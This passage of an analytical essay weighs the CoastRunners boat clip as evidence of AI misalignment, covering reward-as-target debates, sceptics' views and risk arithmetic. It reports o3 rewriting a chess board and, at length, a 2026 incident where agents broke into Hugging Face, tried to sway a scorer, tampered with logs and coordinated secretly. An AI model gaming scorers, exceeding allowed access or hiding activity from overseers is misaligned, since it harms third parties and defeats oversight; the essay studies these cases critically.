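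The usual reply is that one case refutes the claim that a machine would never do anything so foolish. The formula supports this, because the probability of a clip is zero if $p$ is zero. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can highlight potential risks and worst cases, but they want evidence that the behavior recurs. A tennis player who calls a good serve out may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball. The boat clip meets this standard fairly well, because OpenAI reported an average score for the circling agent, which implies more than one game. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a second agent, trained from scratch, would also have circled in the lagoon.

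Refuting "never" mattered more in 2013, when commenters used Murphy's program to do so, than it does now. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are among the best-known sceptics about catastrophic AI risk, cite the boat. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they place it in "a long list of amusing examples from game agents". They accept it as an existence proof but reject the further conclusions others draw from it.

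Murphy's paper is an exception to the selection problem because he reported every game he tried. One of the seven ended in a permanent pause. The seven weren't a random sample of Nintendo games, and even if they had been, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of such endings would run from about 0.4 to 58 per cent, which is too wide to be of much use.

A count also depends on what the researchers decide to include. Summerfield and colleagues accept a later result from the chess experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse the engine, when the model might just have played badly.

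### Whether the boat wanted points

"Optimised a stated score" can mean that training changed the boat's policy in ways that raised the score, which nobody disputes. It can also mean that the trained agent was aiming at the score as it steered. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the first kind of goal a success metric and the second a target state. Points were the boat's success metric, but the clip doesn't show whether they were also its target state.

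In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward generally won't be a trained agent's main target. In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. When the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training has strengthened only its decisions about trash. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have just one of them.

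Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mainly pursue other things. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that go to red things as strongly as agents that go to the goal. In the lagoon, scoring points coincided with hitting targets, getting bursts of turbo and driving in a particular circle, so training could have taught the boat to pursue any of these.

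An experiment could have helped show what the boat was responding to. The Universe agents received the game's pixels, presumably including the score, so engineers could have frozen the displayed score while leaving the targets in place. Continued circling would suggest that the agent was steering by the targets or repeating a route, while leaving the lagoon would suggest that it had been responding to the score. Nothing OpenAI published mentions such a test.

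Critics of the essay answer that the choice of algorithm matters, and that an agent which plans by predicting reward really does have reward as its target. Turner accepts part of this. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which use reward to adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The three clips divide along this line:

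| Program | How it picks an action | Is the score its target while it plays? |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's playfun | Simulates futures and compares their scores | Yes, in a plain sense |
| Apple agents | Take the action with the highest estimated future reward | Partly: the estimate guides them, but they don't look ahead |
| OpenAI's boat | Unpublished | Unknown |

Playfun, the only program of the three that doesn't use reinforcement learning, is therefore the one that most clearly pursues its score.

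Others defend talk of goals as useful shorthand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun applied this idea to another game, where an agent earned reward for opening chests with keys. They trained the agent in levels where keys were scarce. When they tested it in levels with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect all of them, though it needed only half. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Saying that the agent was after keys is useful because it explains this odd behavior, which a description of it as being after reward does not.

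This kind of shorthand is worth using when it predicts what an agent will do in a new situation, but the boat clip shows only one situation.

Summerfield and colleagues object to mental language that goes beyond the evidence. They quote claims from studies that models "understand that they are scheming" and are "willing" to take harmful actions. Clark also used "willing" to describe his boat. They compare a language model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells an audience little about what the actor would do offstage. They also suggest repeating alarming experiments with a harmless story. A model that wavered between conflicting instructions about desserts would hardly seem sinister, though the test might have the same structure as one about shutting down. The apple game could be changed in the same way. If the beam were a voucher that sent the other player to a café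 for 25 steps, the agents could learn the same policy, but there would have been no headlines about killer instinct.

Such language appears well beyond games. Prospect quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that researchers are "catching our AIs lying" and are fairly sure that the systems knew their statements were false. Supporting that claim would require evidence that a system represented the truth accurately while stating something else. The question of lying does not arise for the boat, because it made no statements.

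The numbered argument doesn't assume that the system has goals, since a system that scores well by doing the wrong thing can cause harm whether or not it wants anything. But predictions that an AI will hide its behavior or resist being switched off do assume something like a target that persists when circumstances change. The boat provides no evidence about this, since nobody reported trying to stop it. Turner's argument, if it is right, answers only part of the worry. In a footnote to Turner's essay, his colleague Quintin Pope remarks that the trash robot might still want control of the button, to prevent anyone from changing its values.

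### Similar training and better scores

The second premise holds only if "similar" is read fairly loosely. Narayanan and Kapoor associate the boat with one design, reinforcement learning that optimises a single objective over a long time. They call this setting "notorious" for misalignment and recommend research on alternatives. They expect that agents built this way "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world work.

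Unlike the boat, today's language models learn from huge amounts of text before developers train them with reinforcement learning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed how this earlier training changes what reward teaches. Reinforcement learning can still cause similar problems in language models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, describes current systems as pursuing "apparent task success" and attributes this mostly to poor reinforcement learning.

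Proxies also cause problems without reinforcement learning. An American health-care algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm flagged fewer than half of the Black patients who should have received extra care. This case is better evidence than the boat that proxies matter in important systems. But the algorithm was not an agent trained to search for high scores, so claims about such agents still need evidence like the boat.

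As many people who hear about the boat point out, OpenAI chose a bad score. This may be easy to fix in a game, because everyone agrees where the course is and when a boat has finished.

One argument is that good scores are hard to write for open-ended work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners fit this description if its makers put them there to draw players round the course.

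Suppose a company trains an agent to run its help desk. The company wants to solve customers' problems and believes frequent replies help, so it gives the agent 10 points for each solved case and 1 point for each reply. An agent that works properly solves five cases an hour with three replies each and earns 65 points. An agent that breaks its answers into fragments solves two cases an hour, sends 60 replies and earns 80 points. The company can fix this by dropping the points for replies, so that the first agent earns 50 points and the second earns 20.

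But someone still has to decide when a case is solved, and most office work has no outcome as easy to check as the finish line in CoastRunners. If customers decide by ticking a box, an agent that badgers eight of them an hour into ticking it earns 80 points, again beating the proper agent's 50. The company could pay experts to check each case, but that would be slow and expensive, and an agent could learn to write answers that merely look right to them.

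Some AI researchers hope to correct rewards as they go, using signals such as user satisfaction. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that one such plan won't work. Satisfaction is another proxy, and chatbots already get good ratings through flattery. Feedback may still greatly improve a score without making it perfect. The reply about open-ended work therefore shows that some errors will probably remain, but not that they will be serious.

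### Too dim or too inventive

The third premise, about capability, depends on what kind of failure the boat clip shows. People have used the clip to argue both that AI is stupid and that it is dangerously clever. In one passage, the Manhattan Institute describes the agent as steering "chaotically" around the track and then credits it with an "out-of-the-box strategy".

The two readings lead to opposite forecasts. A smarter system should do better if the boat circled because it wasn't capable enough to understand racing, but it might find something worse if the boat circled because it was good at finding points. In experiments with nine other faulty rewards, larger networks did worse by the designers' standards on five, which suggests that either can happen.

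A commenter on Murphy's program pointed out in 2013 that the same search can produce both blunders and good moves. A program that ignores human ideas of what looks foolish will sometimes jump into a pit and sometimes find a brilliant route that starts by jumping at an enemy. Human players miss that route because they rule out the first step.

The program steering the boat was skilled at raising its score but had no information about what the designers wanted. It received the pixels and the points but no account of what a race is for, so ignoring the finish line doesn't show that it was stupid.

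This separation also shows why sceptics are partly right when they reply that a smarter machine would know what people meant. Language models often do know, and will give a sensible answer if asked why a boat race has a finish line. But training can reward a model for an answer that passes a test over one that does what the user wanted, so a model that understands a request may still not carry it out as intended. The boat clip can't show this, because the AI playing the game had no information about what people meant.

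In 2016, OpenAI wrote that such behavior violates "the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable". That concern applies whether the behavior is silly or ingenious, because in either case the engineers couldn't predict what the system would do.

### From "can" to "likely"

Suppose the first three premises are true. To get from there to serious harm, several more things have to go wrong. For one deployed system,

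$$q = P(\text{flaw}) \times P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{missed}) \times P(\text{serious}),$$

where each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. The objective must have a flaw, the system must find it, the developers must miss this, and the result must be serious. The boat shows that the first two steps can happen together. It also shows the third and fourth failing to happen, since OpenAI noticed the problem and nobody got hurt.

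With invented values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01, $q$ is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Across 10,000 independent systems, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 39 per cent. If developers get ten times better at catching problems, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Two people who agree about the boat can therefore reach very different estimates of the risk if they disagree about how well testing catches problems.

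Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their sceptical case on testing. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the command literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. In their view, organisations give a system important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well, so a machine that lacks common sense would fail long before it could do much damage. They also expect other safeguards, such as cybersecurity and financial controls, to limit what a misaligned system could do.

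The boat clip supports the case for early testing in one respect, since anyone watching could see that something was wrong. But an early test can still miss the problem. OpenAI's internal benchmark of racing ability relied on the game's score, so a manager who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the circling boat. Early tests protect people only when they measure something other than the training score, or when somebody watches the behavior itself.

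A system might also behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some deception has already appeared in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem that developers can work on with better detection, including detection by AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects the claim that control can keep risk low without alignment. The boat clip doesn't support either position on this question, because the boat behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching.

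The two sides also disagree about the word "speculative", which Narayanan and Kapoor apply to catastrophic misalignment. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects to classing risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid arguably supports that objection, because astronomers kept measuring it even though the risk was speculative.

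*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, argues that the sceptical essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for the essay's popularity isn't evidence about AI.

Some people argue that even weak evidence should count as a warning when the possible harm is enormous. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes influence how one reads the evidence invites groupthink. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect what people believe, but the stakes can reasonably affect whether people act. If a loss $L$ has probability $p$, a safeguard that costs $C$ and would prevent the loss is worth buying when $p > C/L$. For example, a \$1 million safeguard that would prevent a \$10 billion loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above one in 10,000. A clip can establish that $p$ is above zero, but that isn't enough to decide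 whether to buy the safeguard.

### When agents went after a real scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, then examined the agents' records at OpenAI.

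*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the tasks within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unsanctioned message board.

As with the boat, a score measured the agents' success, and they pursued it by a route their designers didn't want. The designers' choices contributed to this in both cases. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, cites the report's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. An agent given one of these programs could fail honestly or look for another route. In CoastRunners,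 the boat could finish the race, but doing so earned fewer points than the route it took.

The differences matter more for the argument about risk. The boat hit targets, which the game allowed, and the game awarded it points correctly. It never tampered with the scoring system. The Hugging Face agents tried to influence the scorer's judgment, and in doing so they affected a company that had no part in the test.

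The agents also had information that the boat lacked. According to the same commenter, their instructions warned that they would fail if they used an unintended route, and they expected a grader to check. So they knew what the designers wanted and treated it as an obstacle to getting a good grade. This case is more important for anyone who dismissed the boat as too simple to understand its task.

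The behavior also arose differently. The boat learned to circle because training rewarded it, presumably over many games. The Hugging Face agents worked out their approach during the evaluation, by writing out plans and sharing discoveries. In this respect they are more like playfun, which searched for good moves while it played, than like the boat. Behavior varied among the agents. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to manipulate people.

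None of this settles why they did it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. The Redwood Research essay, written three months before the incident, suggested that similar behavior comes from a jumble of habits that worked in training, rather than from coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. The essay still warned that the problem would end in catastrophe if nobody solved it. This partly answers Summerfield's group, because it maintains the concern about risk without describing the behavior as scheming.

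The investigation also had limits. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of the report, says that three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Commenters on the LessWrong page complained that the investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity, had to rely on other OpenAI models to read the records, and had no mandate to explain how the behavior arose. One refused to call the report independent because OpenAI could redact it. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its first visit proved too short. The investigators wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

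The incident has largely replaced the boat clip, which is no longer needed to prove that an AI system can pursue a score in ways its makers didn't want. METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. These cases come from real work, but they don't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody has published how many runs were ordinary.

The boat is still useful for explaining the problem because it had no instructions to disobey, no other agents to persuade and no written thoughts to interpret. It shows that a system can do the wrong thing very well without malice, which helps to know before reading 1,200 agents' messages to one another. But a speaker who uses it to explain the Hugging Face incident should mention that the agents' behavior was much harder to see. Half a minute of video showed what the boat was doing, whereas METR estimated that it used about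 \$400,000 worth of AI processing to study roughly a week of the agents' activity.
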